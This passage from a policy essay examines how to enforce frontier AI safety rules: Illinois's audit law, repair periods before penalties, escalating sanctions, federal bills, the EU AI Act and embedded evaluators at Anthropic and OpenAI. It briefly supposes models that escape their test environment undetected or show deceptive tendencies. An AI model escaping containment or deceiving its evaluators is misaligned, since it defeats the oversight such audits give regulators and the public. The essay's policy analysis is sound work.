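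A similar rule for AI could keep the auditor's notes, and what people tell the auditor, from being used as evidence in a penalty case. It should not protect the underlying facts. If telling an auditor about an escaped model made the escape unusable in court, a company could disclose its worst secrets to the auditor to keep them out of court. Illinois only exempts auditors' working papers that reach the state from public records requests, and doesn't stop the attorney general or a plaintiff from using them.

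The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a danger or a breach, and it requires each large developer to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. This gives the auditor and the state some chance of hearing what managers leave out. Direct testing also helps, because an auditor who runs the model depends less on anyone's honesty.

### Time to repair before a penalty

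Companies would have more reason to report their own violations if doing so early reduced the penalty. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a policy like this, last revised in 2000. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60 can escape the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

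Recovering the savings matters a great deal in AI. A developer that released a model two weeks early by skipping safety tests would gain up to $192 million in the earlier example. If it could keep all of that money by confessing later, it would have a financial incentive to skip the tests.

The environmental policy excludes violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires, so an AI policy copied from it would not cover findings from a mandatory audit. The exclusion makes sense for a factory whose meter records every breach, but less so for a young field like frontier AI, where nobody yet knows what a thorough audit looks like and the state would like companies to show the auditor more than the minimum.

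If the repair period starts only when the auditor finds a fault, a company loses nothing by waiting for the auditor to find it. One solution is to give the full period only for faults the company discloses first, and a much shorter one for faults the auditor discovers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the legal duty begins. That would be an inexpensive way to use the time before 2028, although outsiders would not learn what the trial audit found.

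### Immature standards and frozen metrics

Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for the safety of frontier models. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have run a formal audit. Capitol News Illinois reported that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, raised concerns about the audit requirement during the debate.

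The delay until 2028 partly addresses this. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes it as giving the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise. But waiting alone does not produce standards. Auditors learn what works by doing audits, so the first ones will be poor no matter when they happen.

A mistaken finding would be expensive if it led directly to a hold. Suppose an auditor wrongly reports a dangerous fault and the authority suspends a safe model for two weeks. The company loses about $192 million, and its customers lose a tool they rely on. If auditors made that mistake often, holds would soon lose public and political support.

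Penalties should match the quality of the evidence. A regulator could strictly enforce some requirements from the first day, because it is already possible to establish clearly whether a company ran the tests it promised, gave the auditor access, reported an escape on time and told the truth. It is much harder to judge whether a model's deceptive tendencies are too strong, so a disputed finding on that question should lead to a second test before any suspension.

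The third worry is that a law will preserve a bad measurement, such as the count of impressions in Meta's housing settlement. AI changes faster than advertising, so a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones in 2027 may be useless by 2029, and companies would still spend money on passing it.

A legislature can avoid some of this by writing the question into the law and leaving the test to auditors. The law might require, for example, that a model be unable to leave its test environment undetected, without specifying how to check. But flexible tests give officials more discretion, and a developer can't prepare for a standard it has never seen. The regulator could give developers fair notice by publishing the question, the pass mark and past versions of the test, while keeping the current test cases secret. It would also have to retire old tests on a schedule, because it will be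 tempted to keep a familiar one.

### Graduated sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and become harsher only when a company refuses to cooperate. They drew the sanctions as a pyramid. Advice and warnings are at the base, where most cases end. Fines are higher up, and suspending or revoking a licence is at the top.

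The theory treats regulation as a repeated game. A regulator that punishes every fault immediately teaches companies that wanted to cooperate to hide problems and fight, while one that never punishes teaches companies that only want to save money to ignore it. A regulator that begins gently and escalates after each refusal gives both kinds of company a reason to fix problems early. Its warnings are persuasive only when the company knows that tougher penalties will follow if it refuses to act.

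On this view, the accord is a base with nothing above it. Illinois adds two fines and then stops. A fuller set of steps for a frontier developer might be:

1. The auditor reports the fault privately and sets a date for repair.
2. If the company misses the date, the authority publishes the finding and the company's explanation.
3. A weekly fine begins, set as a share of revenue and doubling each week.
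4. The authority suspends the affected model or use until a retest shows that the fault is gone.

The cost of delay determines how large the weekly fine needs to be. If the fine starts at 0.1% of yearly revenue, the company with $50 billion in revenue pays $50 million in the first week. Holding the model back would cost it about $96 million a week, so it keeps selling. In the second week the fine rises to $100 million, and obeying becomes slightly cheaper. By the fourth week the fine is $400 million. On these numbers, a flat fine of $50 million a week would never make obeying cheaper.

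This approach is weak against catastrophic risks because it treats enforcement as a repeated game, and the first violation could already cause catastrophic harm. If a model may help someone make a biological weapon next week, a warning letter is not enough. The regulator should start with suspension and give the company a quick hearing afterwards.

Officials may also fail to escalate enforcement. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had identified many of the problems but were slow to use their strong legal powers. A law can reduce this risk by making some steps automatic, so that a fine starts without an official's decision and an official who stops it has to give a public reason.

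### Federal bills and European powers

Three proposals before Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, a power Illinois lacks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and that none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by early December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Any delay in approval would cost the company money immediately, as a suspended licence does. The rule would also delay safe models whenever the regulator had too few staff to examine them.

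The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the design argued for above. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which addresses harm to people who are not customers. In the earlier example, raising the company's share of the expected damage from 5% to 60% would raise its expected loss from $1 million to $12 million, enough to justify the $10 million repair. Liability would still not fully cover a disaster larger than the company's assets, because the company would go bankrupt. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

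Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would count as dangerous. The unpublished framework behind the holds of June 2026 had the same problem.

The European Union already has many of the powers in the upper part of the pyramid. Under its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and request access that includes source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in turnover, that is $1.5 billion, or 500 times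 the largest Illinois penalty for one violation.

The Commission could begin using these powers only in August 2026, so there is little record to judge. Europe's privacy authorities seldom fine anyone despite a similar maximum fine, although the Commission has far fewer companies to watch. The Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. Unlike Illinois, it doesn't require them to hire an independent auditor each year, so the Commission may not hear of a fault until something goes wrong.

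### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside evaluators now have better access than either Illinois or the accord guarantees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

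OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication, so Anthropic's terms for METR look somewhat stronger. A short delay can be reasonable while the company repairs a security hole, but an open-ended one could leave a finding unpublished at the model's release, when customers and regulators most need it.

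Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The METR staff may see as much as an examiner does, but METR can only publish, while an examiner's agency can order the bank to act. The companies also chose to let these evaluators in and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome report, much as X replaced the auditor that had criticised it.

A statute could make this kind of access permanent, and Illinois has until January 2028 to amend its own. Under the Illinois law now, the company receives the report first, decides what to redact and writes the summary that most people will read. The simplest change would be to let the auditor publish the report and allow the company only to request specific redactions.
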